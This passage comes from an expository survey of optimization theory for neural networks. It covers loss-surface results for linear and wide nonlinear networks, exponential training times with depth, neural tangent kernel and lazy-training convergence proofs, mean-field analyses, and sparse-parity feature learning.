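Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features of the surface are the same for linear networks with several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that for such networks of any depth and widths, trained with squared error, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. The proof assumes conditions on the data much like the earlier ones, and that the network has no more outputs than inputs.

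Later proofs needed weaker assumptions. *Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) extended the result to convex errors other than the squared error, provided that the hidden layers are wide enough, and showed that it can fail if the error has kinks. Lejay and colleagues proved the result for the squared error assuming only that no input is a linear combination of the others, with no condition on the targets.

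Kawaguchi proved that with one hidden layer every saddle is strict, meaning that the error curves downward in some direction, but that with two or more hidden layers some saddles are not. The origin is a non-strict saddle in the three-weight network with error (1 − abc)². If all the weights move from zero to 0.01, the error falls by about 0.0002 in the two-weight network, by 0.000002 in the three-weight network and by 2 × 10⁻²⁰ in a network with ten weights in a row. Kawaguchi left open how to escape such saddles efficiently.

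Lejay and colleagues ran experiments in which descent quickly reached a "thalweg", a valley floor that contains all the stationary points, and followed it past the saddles to the global minimum. They have not proved how quickly this happens.

### Time that grows exponentially with depth

Proofs that gradient descent trains deep linear networks have needed special starting weights or have given no time limit. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, reviews three of them from 2018:

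- Peter Bartlett and colleagues started each layer as an exact copy of its input. They proved that training takes polynomial time for some targets and never succeeds for others.
- Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that training takes polynomial time if the starting weights meet certain conditions, which the usual random weights generally do not.
- Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved that the error approaches its lowest value on linearly separable classes, but gave no limit on the time.

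The failures in Bartlett and colleagues' setting resemble the failure of the two-weight network when it starts with a = −b and its weights shrink towards the saddle.

Shamir studied networks with L layers and one unit per layer, so the output is the input multiplied by L weights. The weights start at random with mean 0 and variance 1, the standard choice for this width. With a probability that approaches 1 as L grows, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in L to get within a fixed distance of the lowest error. This holds even if the learning rate is exponentially large in L.

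This happens because the slope for each weight contains the product of all the other weights. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, their average size is about 0.8. With L = 50, the product of the other 49 has an average size of about 0.8⁴⁹, or 0.00002, and in most starts it is below a trillionth. Shamir proved that the slopes are also tiny everywhere near the starting point, so descent takes exponentially long to leave the area. A guarantee that the gradient becomes small doesn't help here, because the gradient is already small at the start of training.

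Starting all the weights near 1 avoids tiny slopes at first, but if the target is negative, the slopes become tiny later. In Shamir's example with seven weights and target −1, all the weights shrink together until their product nears zero, where progress almost stops. Eventually one weight becomes negative, and the others grow until the product reaches the target. Shamir also proved that a number of steps roughly exponential in L is enough, so the estimate is nearly exact.

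Wider networks may avoid this problem, because a product of matrices can usually go around zero, while a product of single numbers must pass through it to change sign. Shamir trained linear networks with 25 units per layer and two to eight layers, 50 times for each depth and type of starting weights. Training time seemed to grow exponentially with depth for the standard random weights and when each layer started very close to a copy of its input, but not when the layers started somewhat further from a copy. Exponential times were not particularly common in Shamir's other experiments. The theorem still rules out a general proof that a surface without bad minima and a random start together guarantee training in feasible time (claim 5).

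### Nonlinear networks with a hidden unit for every example

For nonlinear networks, most positive results require a hidden layer with at least as many units as there are training examples. In 2017 Quynh Nguyen and Matthias Hein showed that, in networks with such a layer, stationary points that meet certain extra conditions are global minima. Later proofs covered the whole surface but reached a weaker conclusion.

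Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, asked whether every weight setting has a path to a global minimum that never goes uphill. If some setting has no such path, the surface has a bad valley. More exactly, take all the weight settings with error at or below some level. A bad valley is a connected piece of this set that contains no global minimum. They proved that networks with one hidden layer and m ≥ n have no bad valleys, for any continuous type of unit and any data.

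The path can be constructed explicitly. Each hidden unit produces a list of n outputs, one for each example. If n of these lists are linearly independent, some choice of output weights fits every target exactly. Moving the output weights in a straight line to these values brings every output closer to its target, so the error decreases along the whole path.

If fewer than n lists are independent, at least one unit is redundant, because its list is a combination of the others. We can gradually reduce its output weight to zero and adjust the other units' output weights to compensate, so the network's output never changes. Its incoming weights then have no effect on the output, so we can change them until its list is independent of the others. Repeating this gives n independent lists, unless the units can't produce that many, in which case the lists already allow the best fit the network can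 reach.

Part of this path is flat, and gradient descent does not move on flat ground. Venturi and colleagues point out that the absence of bad valleys doesn't guarantee that descent converges to a global minimum. They also proved that with unlimited data, however large the width m, some distribution of inputs and targets creates arbitrarily bad valleys for ReLU and logistic units. But if the task meets a smoothness condition, there is usually a path from a ReLU network's random starting weights along which the error never rises and ends within roughly 1/m of the best possible.

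### Bad minima without bad basins

Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, proved a similar result about basins for networks of any depth whose last hidden layer has at least n units. A basin is a bounded set of weight settings surrounded on all sides by strictly higher error, and it is bad if it contains no global minimum.

A bad local minimum need not lie in a bad basin. Suppose a network has one ReLU hidden unit with incoming weight a and output weight b, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. The error is (1 − b × ReLU(a))². When a is negative, the unit outputs 0 and small changes to the weights leave the error at 1, so every such point is a bad local minimum. But from a = −1 and b = 1, we can raise a to 0 without changing the error, then raise it to 1 as the error falls to 0. Gradient descent never follows this path from a negative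 a because the gradient there is zero.

Li and colleagues also showed that the width condition cannot be loosened, because with n − 1 hidden units some data sets create a bad basin. They noted that the condition is not far from practice, since the widest layers of two well-known image networks had 3 million and 1.3 million units and the standard training set had about 1.2 million images. Those layers were not the last hidden ones, but a second theorem covers this case if each later layer is no wider than the one before it and the output of each unit in those layers only rises or only falls as its input increases.

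For decades, researchers accepted a theorem that a network with one hidden layer of at least n logistic units has no bad minima. Ding, Li and Sun refuted it in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019). They had first conjectured that wide networks with suitable units have no bad minima, and they proved this for one training example and then for two. Their proof failed for three, which led them to a counterexample.

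Three training examples are enough to show how a bad minimum can exist at any width. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1, with targets 0, 3 and 0. The hidden units are softplus units, which output ln(1 + eᵗ) for a total input t. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU that curves upwards everywhere. If all the output weights are positive, the network's output also curves upwards as a function of the input, so it can't fit the peak in the targets. The lowest total squared error such a function can reach is 6, by outputting 1 for all three inputs.

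The network gives this answer if all the incoming weights are zero and the output weights are positive and sum to 1/ln 2, about 1.44. A small change to the weights leaves the output weights positive, so the error cannot fall below 6. This holds for any number of hidden units, although three are enough to fit the examples exactly if some output weights are negative.

With two or more units, this minimum is not in a bad basin. The units are identical, so we can raise one output weight and lower another by the same amount until one is negative, and the error stays at 6. Bending the unit with the negative weight then lowers the error. A wide network is also unlikely to start training with all its output weights positive. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all m are positive is 1 in 2^m.

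The table lists the conditions for the results on wide networks.

| Result | Units | Width | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venturi and colleagues | any continuous | one hidden layer, m ≥ n | any | no bad valleys |
| Li, Ding and Sun | any continuous | last hidden layer has at least n units | inputs all differ in one coordinate | no bad basins |
| Ding, Li and Sun | almost any smooth nonlinear | last hidden layer has at least 2 units | almost any inputs with d below about √n, specially chosen targets | bad minima exist |
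| Ding, Li and Sun | logistic | one hidden layer, m ≥ n | d = 1, n ≥ 5, a range of targets with non-zero volume | bad minima exist |

For units with a straight section, such as the ReLU, Ding and colleagues found bad minima for almost all data. They concluded only that the absence of bad minima may not explain why width helps, and did not claim that wide networks are hard to train.

Safran and Shamir found that a few extra hidden units can help well before m reaches n when the targets come from another ReLU network. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) analyses a similar setting. When the trained and target networks had equal widths, training ended at a few distinct error levels, each belonging to a family of bad minima. When the target network had 17 hidden units, giving the trained network two extra units almost removed them.

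### The spin-glass argument

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) used a statistical approach to try to show that bad minima are rare in large networks. The rough intuition is that a stationary point is a minimum only if the surface curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were independently equally likely to curve up or down, a stationary point with 1,000 directions would be a minimum with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

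They started from an exact description of a ReLU network. Its output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it, provided that every unit on the path is on. They then simplified this sum with several assumptions:

- Each path has its own independent, normally distributed input. In reality paths share inputs. Their test images had 100 pixels, so a network with 25 hidden units has 2,500 paths but only 100 different inputs.
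- Each path is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs. In a ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are on.
- A small number of distinct weights is enough. There is some evidence for this. Choromanska and colleagues restricted a network's weights to three values and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy.
- Every combination of L distinct weights occurs about equally often among the paths. This is an idealization.
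- The squares of the weights add up to a fixed total, which ordinary training does not enforce.

With these assumptions, the error becomes a random polynomial of degree L on a sphere. Physicists know this function as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose parts interact irregularly. Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý had already shown that, in a large system, nearly all stationary points with few or no downhill directions lie in a narrow band just above the lowest energy. Above the band, nearly all are saddles with many downhill directions.

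Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that training reaches this band and that the minima in it are about equally good. They added that finding the global minimum takes exponentially long and is not worth doing, because it often fits the training data too closely. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units on scaled-down images of digits. The final errors varied less from run to run in larger networks, as in their spin-glass simulations. This fits the theory, but they measured errors on test images, and the theory is about errors on the training data.

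Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked which could be dropped. Kawaguchi pointed out that if all of them are kept, the targets disappear from the error. The surface is then the same for every task, so the theory gives the same result for an easy task and for an unknown parity that gradient descent cannot learn.

Kawaguchi dropped most of the assumptions but still treated the paths through the network as switching on at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this randomness turns the ReLU network into a linear one, which has no bad local minima. Yun and colleagues proved that real ReLU networks do have bad local minima for almost all data, so Kawaguchi's result for ReLU networks depends mostly on the remaining assumption.

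Soudry and Hoffer avoided this replacement in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (2018). For networks with one hidden layer of piecewise linear units, they argued that the total volume of the regions containing bad minima shrinks exponentially toward zero as n grows. This isn't yet a result about training, because a region's volume doesn't determine how many starting points lead into it.

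### A surface without traps for a task that is hard to learn

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the error surfaces of tree tensor networks, which can compute parity. The main theorems were checked by computer. The units of these networks form a tree. Each unit receives a list of numbers from each branch below it and outputs weighted sums of products, with one factor from each list. If (0, 1) represents true and (1, 0) represents false, a unit can compute XOR or any other logical gate on two inputs, so a tree of units can compute any parity.

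Suppose some weights produce the target function exactly, and the error is an average over all possible inputs. Then a local minimum is global if its weights are as small as they can be without changing the network's function. In the two-weight network, the weights are that small when a² = b². Whether or not the weights meet this condition, a path leads from every point that isn't a global minimum to a point with lower error, and the error never rises along the way.

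But the statistical-query bound still applies, so gradient descent cannot learn an unknown parity in a polynomial number of steps. Furman and colleagues trace the difficulty to saddles that are far flatter than strict ones. For the parity of d inputs, they found a saddle where the network has learned half the task. Near it, the error falls no faster than about the (d/2)th power of the distance moved. With 40 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the error by about 10⁻²⁰. They conjecture that other hard tasks produce similar saddles.

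## Proofs for very wide networks

Gradient descent may not reach the lowest point even when an error surface has no bad basins, so a full convergence proof has to follow the weights through training. In 2018 several groups did this for networks with far more hidden units than training examples. They proved claims 3, 4 and 5 together by showing that, from random starting weights, gradient descent very probably brings the training error to zero at a known rate. This is the closest anyone has come to the perceptron theorem for ordinary nonlinear networks. The proofs rely on the hidden units barely changing during training, which is also the main objection to them.

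### An equation for the outputs

Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave the simplest of these proofs. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) × the sum of aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x) over all hidden units r.

The incoming weights wᵣ start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each output weight aᵣ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The error is half the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets.

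The proof tracks the n outputs instead of the weights. Let uᵢ be the output on example i and yᵢ its target. A unit affects uᵢ only if it is on for xᵢ, and then the slope of uᵢ with respect to wᵣ is aᵣxᵢ/√m. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps therefore moves the unit's weights at the rate

dwᵣ/dt = −(aᵣ/√m) × the sum of (uⱼ − yⱼ)xⱼ over the examples j for which the unit is on.

To find how fast uᵢ changes, we multiply this by the slope of uᵢ and add up over the units. Since aᵣ² is 1, the signs disappear:

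duᵢ/dt = −the sum of Hᵢⱼ(uⱼ − yⱼ) over all examples j,

where Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × the share of hidden units that are on for both xᵢ and xⱼ.

In matrix form, du/dt = −H(u − y). The entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much a correction on example j changes the output on example i. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler studied H in infinitely wide networks in 2018 and called it the neural tangent kernel. For other networks, we get Hᵢⱼ by multiplying the slopes of the two outputs with respect to each weight and adding up the products.

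### Why the error shrinks exponentially

The equation is exact at any width, but H changes whenever a hidden unit switches on or off for some example. Suppose instead that H stayed constant and its smallest eigenvalue λ were positive. Then e·He would be at least λ|e|² for every list of errors e = u − y. Since the squared length |e|² falls at the rate 2e·He, it would fall at a rate of at least 2λ|e|², and so would shrink at least exponentially.

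With infinitely many random units, the share that is on for both of two inputs becomes a probability, (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. From now on, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of this limiting H. Du and colleagues show that λ is positive if no two inputs are parallel, but it can still be tiny. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 0.01 radians, about half a degree, λ is about 0.0016, because the network can hardly change one output without changing the other. Like the margin γ in the perceptron theorem, λ measures how difficult the data are, and a very small value of either can make the guarantee useless.

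### Why H barely changes

A wide network can change its outputs a lot while each unit changes very little. If each of m units moves its weights by about 1/√m, and the output is the sum of their contributions times 1/√m, the output can change by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1, whatever m is.

By the rate equation, no unit's weights move faster than √(n/m) × |e|. If the squared error decays like e^(−λt), each unit's weights move a total distance of at most 2√(n/m) × |e₀|/λ, where e₀ is the list of errors at the start. Making the network four times as wide halves this bound.

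A unit switches on or off for an example only if its total wᵣ·x crosses zero. For inputs of length 1, the starting total is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the chance that it lies within a small distance R of zero is at most 0.8R. If no unit's weights move further than R from their starting values, at most a fraction of about 0.8R of the units can switch for that example, and H barely changes.

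Each claim depends on the other, since H stays close to its starting value only if the error decays, and the error is sure to decay only if H stays close. A proof by contradiction avoids the circularity. If some unit did move further than R, there would be a first moment when this happened. Until then H would have been close to its starting value, so the error would have been decaying and no unit could have moved as far as R. Therefore no unit ever moves further than R.

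The width condition ensures that the weights move less than R. To keep H close enough with probability 1 − δ, R must be at most about δλ/n². The length of e₀ is at most about √(n/δ), so the weights move less than R if √m is at least a constant times n³/(λ²δ^1.5).

### The theorem

Du and colleagues assume that every input has length 1, that the targets are bounded and that λ is positive. If m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ⁴δ³), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start,

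|u(t) − y|² ≤ e^(−λt) × |u(0) − y|².

The same width is enough for training with finite steps if the step size η is at most of order λ/n². Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ/2, so at the largest allowed η the number of steps needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to n²/λ². Training both layers with infinitely small steps requires a width larger by a logarithmic factor.

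This is a learning theorem because it proves that plain gradient descent, under explicit conditions, reaches a global minimum with zero error in a bounded time. It does not contradict the proofs that training is NP-complete, because it requires the network to grow with n.

The theorem holds for any bounded targets, including random ones, so it cannot imply that the network is right on new inputs (claim 6). In one experiment, Du and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random inputs with random targets. The wider networks trained faster, fewer of their units switched on or off, and their weights moved less, as the proof predicts.

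### XOR with 65 million hidden units

To apply the theorem to XOR, we write the inputs as (±1, ±1)/√2, so that each has length 1. Two neighbouring corners of the square are perpendicular, so their entry in H is zero. Opposite corners have xᵢ·xⱼ = −1, but a unit that is on for one of them is off for the other, so their entry is zero as well. Each corner has xᵢ·xᵢ = 1 and half the random units are on for it. The limiting H is therefore half the identity matrix, and λ is ½. (Opposite corners lie on one line, so XOR fails the simple test that no two inputs are parallel, but that test is only a convenient way to guarantee a positive λ.)

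With n = 4, λ = ½ and δ = 0.1, the width n⁶/(λ⁴δ³) is 4,096 × 16 × 1,000, or about 65.5 million hidden units before multiplying by the unknown constant, compared with the two that Rumelhart and colleagues used in 1985.

Most of this is slack in the proof. For XOR, the entries of H off the diagonal stay zero throughout training, so correcting the output at one corner never changes the output at another. Training with infinitely small steps is certain to succeed if, for each corner, some unit starts out on there and has an output weight with the same sign as the corner's label. Every unit is on for one of the two corners labelled −1 and one of the two labelled +1. Its output weight matches the label of exactly one of them, so each unit meets the condition for one corner, picked at random from the four. Four units could be enough with luck. With 13, the chance that every corner has such a unit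 is about 91%, which meets the same δ of 0.1.

### Deep networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to ReLU networks with L layers. They require that the training inputs all be different and that the width be at least a polynomial in n, L and 1/s, where s is the smallest distance between two inputs. Gradient descent then reaches an error of ε in a number of steps polynomial in these quantities, times log(1/ε). The theorem covers training on batches, classification, convolutional networks and residual networks, which add each block's input to its output.

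The difficulty was depth, which makes training exponentially slow in Shamir's linear networks with one unit per layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that signals neither explode nor vanish as they pass through very wide ReLU layers. As a result, the error surface is nearly convex within a fairly large region around the random starting weights, and training never has to leave that region.

Difan Zou and colleagues proved a similar result for deep ReLU networks. Du and several co-authors published a theorem for deep networks with smooth units, in which the guaranteed training time is exponential in the depth L for plain networks and polynomial for residual ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that this gap comes from the method of proof, since their own bound is polynomial for both. They concede that their polynomials are "quite large", and did not try to reduce them.

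### How wide is wide enough?

Bounds of this kind require networks much wider than those used in practice. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, calculates that a data set of only 100 examples requires a width of at least 10⁸, or a thousand times that for a 90% guarantee. Networks designed for a million images have widths only slightly more than 10⁴.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, reduced the width required for networks with one hidden layer. For smooth units and inputs spread at random over a sphere, gradient descent fits any targets once the number of hidden weights, m × d, exceeds a constant times n². For ReLU units, the threshold is a constant times n⁴/d². If we ignore the constants, these formulas give about 800,000 smooth units or 200 million ReLU units for CIFAR-10. In their experiments, an m × d a few times larger than n was enough,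 which would be a few dozen units for CIFAR-10.

*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) lowered the required width below n² for networks with both layers trained from standard starting weights. Other proofs needed a width only proportional to n, but they assumed either starting weights that lead to lazy training or that only one layer is trained.

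Classification can require much less width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) credits Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky with a proof for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and the logistic loss, in which the width grows only like a power of log n. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) cites a similar bound for deep networks, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proved in 2021. Their proof assumes that the data can be separated with a margin, so it can't cover arbitrary labels.

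| Result | Network | Width (up to constants) | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer | n⁶/(λ⁴δ³) | λ > 0 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | one hidden layer, smooth units | n²/d | random inputs, output weights fixed |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | one hidden ReLU layer | n⁴/d³ | random inputs, output weights fixed |
| Song and colleagues | one hidden layer | below n² | standard assumptions on the data |
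| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep ReLU | a large polynomial in n, L and 1/s | distinct inputs |
| Ji and Telgarsky | one hidden ReLU layer | a power of log n | logistic loss |
| Zixiang Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU | a power of log n and log(1/ε) | data with a margin |

Another way to avoid great width is to restrict the data. Mu and Klabjan cite a 2026 result by Chatterjee that allows a network of any size, provided that the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. This restriction is strong because, if such inputs are linearly independent, a single linear unit with no hidden layer can fit any targets.

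### Lazy training

When the weights barely move during training, the slopes of the network's output with respect to the weights barely change either. The output is then very nearly its starting value plus a weighted sum of fixed features, which are the slopes at the start. This is called the lazy regime. Training this approximation is a convex problem, like training a linear unit.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training results from the scale of the output rather than the width itself. Even the two-weight network can be lazy. Suppose its output is c × ab, its target is 1, and training starts at a = 1, b = 0. When c = 1, infinitely small steps move the weights to about a = 1.27 and b = 0.79, so both change a lot. When c = 100, b only has to reach 0.01 and a stays within 0.0001 of where it started, so the network behaves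 like a linear unit whose only weight is b.

The factor in front of the sum has the same effect in a wide layer. Training becomes lazier as the width m grows if the factor is 1/√m, as in Du and colleagues' network, but not if it is 1/m. Laziness is therefore a consequence of how the theorists set up the network. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also points out that infinite width does not force training to be lazy.

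Chizat and colleagues then trained each of two widened image networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once with the output multiplied by 10⁷ to make training lazy. Lazy training reduced accuracy on test images from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a residual network. Older methods with fixed features, which learn only the output weights, reach 82% to 84% on the same task. A lazy network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4%, more than the other two lazy networks, so accuracy also depends on the design.

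The lazy networks also did badly on their training images, classifying 61% and 55% correctly, although they had more than enough weights to fit all of them. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to very small eigenvalues of H, which correspond to directions in which the linearized network learns extremely slowly. An exponential guarantee of e^(−λt) is little use if λ is so small that training would take impractically long.

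They do not dispute that a standard network becomes lazy as the width of all its layers goes to infinity, but they conclude that networks that perform well are far from that limit.

### What fixed features cannot learn

A proof about the training error does not show whether fixed hidden features suit the task. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that random features do not suit some very simple targets. Their predictor is a weighted sum of k features chosen at random before training, and training changes only the weights of the sum. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a single ReLU unit with a weight vector of norm d² and a suitable bias.

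They showed that if the average squared error is 1/50 or less, then k times the largest weight in the sum must be exponentially large in d. So either the number of features or the weights in the sum must be enormous. An error of 1/50 is a strict requirement, because the target unit's weights are so large that its outputs can be very large too. If the features are built from randomly weighted sums of the inputs, as in an ordinary network, the same bound holds whatever the direction of the target unit's weights.

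Gradient descent can learn a single ReLU unit from Gaussian inputs without any of this, by turning the unit towards the right direction. (The proofs usually leave out the weight on the constant input, but Yehudai and Shamir don't consider this omission a real obstacle.) A theory in which hidden units don't turn therefore doesn't explain how a network learns even one unit.

Fixed random features also have a long history. Yehudai and Shamir trace the idea to the random connections in Rosenblatt's perceptron, and Minsky and Papert's theorems of 1969 were about a machine whose partial predicates never change. The proof in the lazy regime works by showing that a multilayer network stays close to a machine of this kind, with a vast number of random predicates and a single layer of trained weights, for which convergence was never the difficulty.

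### What the lazy regime does explain

Still, in these theorems training can change all the hidden weights, and the error surface is not convex. The proofs show that gradient descent nevertheless finds a global minimum, which nobody had shown before for ordinary nonlinear networks trained on arbitrary labels. Yehudai and Shamir call the results "a significant and insightful advance".

They also give a precise reason why extra hidden units help, as Rumelhart and colleagues had suggested in 1986. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem for random inputs, the weights travel a total distance of order √n, which is much less than the length of the starting weight vector, about √(md). In a wide enough network, almost every random start has a global minimum close by, and the surface between them is nearly convex, so training finishes before it reaches any distant barriers.

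Lazy networks can also predict well on new inputs if the task suits their features. Yehudai and Shamir prove that wide networks with one hidden layer learn low-degree polynomials from random examples, although the width in their proof grows exponentially with the degree. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* notes that the linear theory matches real training in some experiments, but that linearized networks are significantly less powerful than fully trained ones.

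### Letting the units move

The other way to study very wide networks is to multiply the sum by 1/m instead of 1/√m, which makes the output an average over the hidden units. Each unit then has to move by a distance that doesn't shrink as m grows, so the features change during training. Researchers call this infinite-width limit the mean-field limit, a term from physics.

A network with infinitely many units can be described by a distribution, which gives the share of units in each region of the space of possible weights. The error is a convex function of this distribution if it is a convex function of the network's outputs. In the two-weight network, averaging the solutions a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 weight by weight gives a = b = 0, which is not a solution. Averaging them as distributions instead gives a network with half its units at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). Its output is the average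 of ab, which is 1, as required.

Convexity does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the minimum, however. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the units to the particles of a gas. Particles move continuously, so if all of them sit in two separate regions, the share in each region can change only if some cross the space between. The straight line from one distribution to a better one may change these shares without any crossing, so gradient descent cannot always follow it. For example, if every unit of the two-weight kind starts at a = b = 0, none of them moves, although the error is not at its minimum.

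Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that if the starting distribution covers every direction, and training with infinitely small steps converges to a limiting distribution, then that limit is a global minimum.

Suppose the distribution approached a limit that was not a global minimum. Because the error is convex in the distribution, adding a unit in some direction would lower the error. Some units already point in that direction, because continuous movement cannot open a gap in a distribution that surrounds the origin. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU unit multiplies its contribution by four, so the error gradient keeps pushing those units outwards. They grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges.

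The argument needs infinitely many units, because a finite number cannot cover every direction. The XOR example with 13 units has the same problem on a small scale. Training can fail there when some corner has no suitable unit, and adding units makes this less likely. In Chizat and Bach's test with two inputs and targets from a network of four ReLU units, training failed with 5 hidden units and succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, slightly more units than the target needed were enough, while a grid of fixed units with trained output weights needed a number that grew exponentially with the dimension.

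The theorem assumes that training converges, which Chizat and Bach expected to be true in reasonable cases but could not prove. It gives no bound on the training time or the width required. It also doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks exactly, because the kink in the ReLU makes the path of training with infinitely small steps ill-defined. Chizat and Bach instead used a modified network in which each weight is replaced by its square, with the original sign kept. Of the six claims, the theorem gives a form of claim 4 if training converges, and it does not address claim 5.

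Mei and colleagues proved more about finite networks. If stochastic gradient descent uses each example once and takes small steps, and m is much larger than the number of weights per unit, the distribution of units closely follows an equation for the infinite network. They used this equation to calculate the course of training in simple cases, such as separating two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. A simulation of that task with 800 hidden units and 40 inputs matched the calculation. The equation also predicts cases in which training fails.

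They also proved a general convergence result for a modified rule, which adds random noise to each step and shrinks the weights slightly. The noise spreads units into every region, so no region stays empty. Training then approaches the minimum of a slightly altered error, which includes penalties for large weights and for very uneven distributions of units. The number of steps needed doesn't depend on m, but it can depend on d.

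### Finite and deep versions by 2026

Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extended Chizat and Bach's theorem to more kinds of units, including the smooth ReLU-like functions GELU and SiLU, and to networks with several outputs. They also covered a single transformer attention layer in the limit of infinitely many attention heads, which are the layer's parallel units. The theorem now allows normally distributed starting weights, but it still assumes that training converges.

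Results that do not assume infinite width need other restrictions. Petit and colleagues cite a proof that the training error of wide networks falls exponentially under the 1/m scaling, but the proof keeps the output weights fixed and requires linearly independent inputs. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) gives a mean-field analysis in which the width, number of examples and training time are all polynomial, but it covers only one type of target function. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* claims exponential convergence at a fixed finite width, but for a rule that rescales the gradient much as the Gauss–Newton method does. Wang's theorem covers ordinary gradient descent outside the lazy regime, but it shows only that training reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point.

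Depth makes the mean-field limit harder to define, because a unit in a middle layer depends on the whole distribution of units below it. Huy Tuan Pham and Phan-Minh Nguyen proved global convergence for three-layer networks in this regime. Others have treated recurrent networks and networks of infinite depth, again under assumptions such as convergence of the weights or a small starting error. Petit and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a general theory for finite nonlinear networks from any starting point, without lazy scaling or special structure, "remains elusive".

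## Proofs that training finds useful features for chosen tasks

The theorems about lazy training cover any targets, but only because the hidden units barely change. Other proofs assume a particular input distribution and a particular family of targets, such as parities of a few inputs, and show that gradient descent makes the hidden units respond to the inputs that the target depends on. Within that family, such a theorem covers claims 4 to 6 together, because it bounds both the number of training steps and the error on new inputs.

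### Parity of a few inputs among many

Suppose each of d inputs is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k inputs determine the label. With k = 2, this is XOR with d − 2 irrelevant inputs. Gradient descent cannot learn the parity of an arbitrary unknown subset, but when k is small the statistical-query bound is only about d^k, so a positive theorem is still possible.

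Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task, with d up to 30 and k up to 4. They varied the type of unit, the starting weights, the loss and the batch size (1 to 1,024). With the best of four learning rates, nearly every combination reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The smallest ReLU networks and a small transformer needed batches of at least 16.

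In most runs the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The evidence suggests that the network did not find the right subset by luck, although this pattern looks like random search. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some random searches would have. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network saw.

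### A faint signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues found the explanation in the first gradient. In the simplest case, a single ReLU unit has d inputs, with d odd, and all its weights are 1. If the loss is −y × output, where y is the label, the gradient for weight i is minus the average of yxᵢ, with yxᵢ counted as zero on examples where the unit is off.

If input i is relevant, yxᵢ is a product of k − 1 inputs, because xᵢ appears twice and xᵢ² = 1. If input i is irrelevant, yxᵢ is a product of k + 1 inputs. The unit is on when most inputs are +1, and this correlates more strongly with a product of few inputs than with a product of many. The weights on relevant inputs therefore get larger slopes.

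For d = 101 and k = 2, the slopes are about 0.04 for the relevant weights and 0.0004 for the others. For k = 4, they are about 0.0004 and 0.00001. Averaging over B examples leaves random noise of roughly 1/√B in each slope, so the larger slopes stand out only with more than about 600 examples for k = 2 and about 6 million for k = 4. In general, the larger slopes are about d^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting them takes about d^(k−1) examples.

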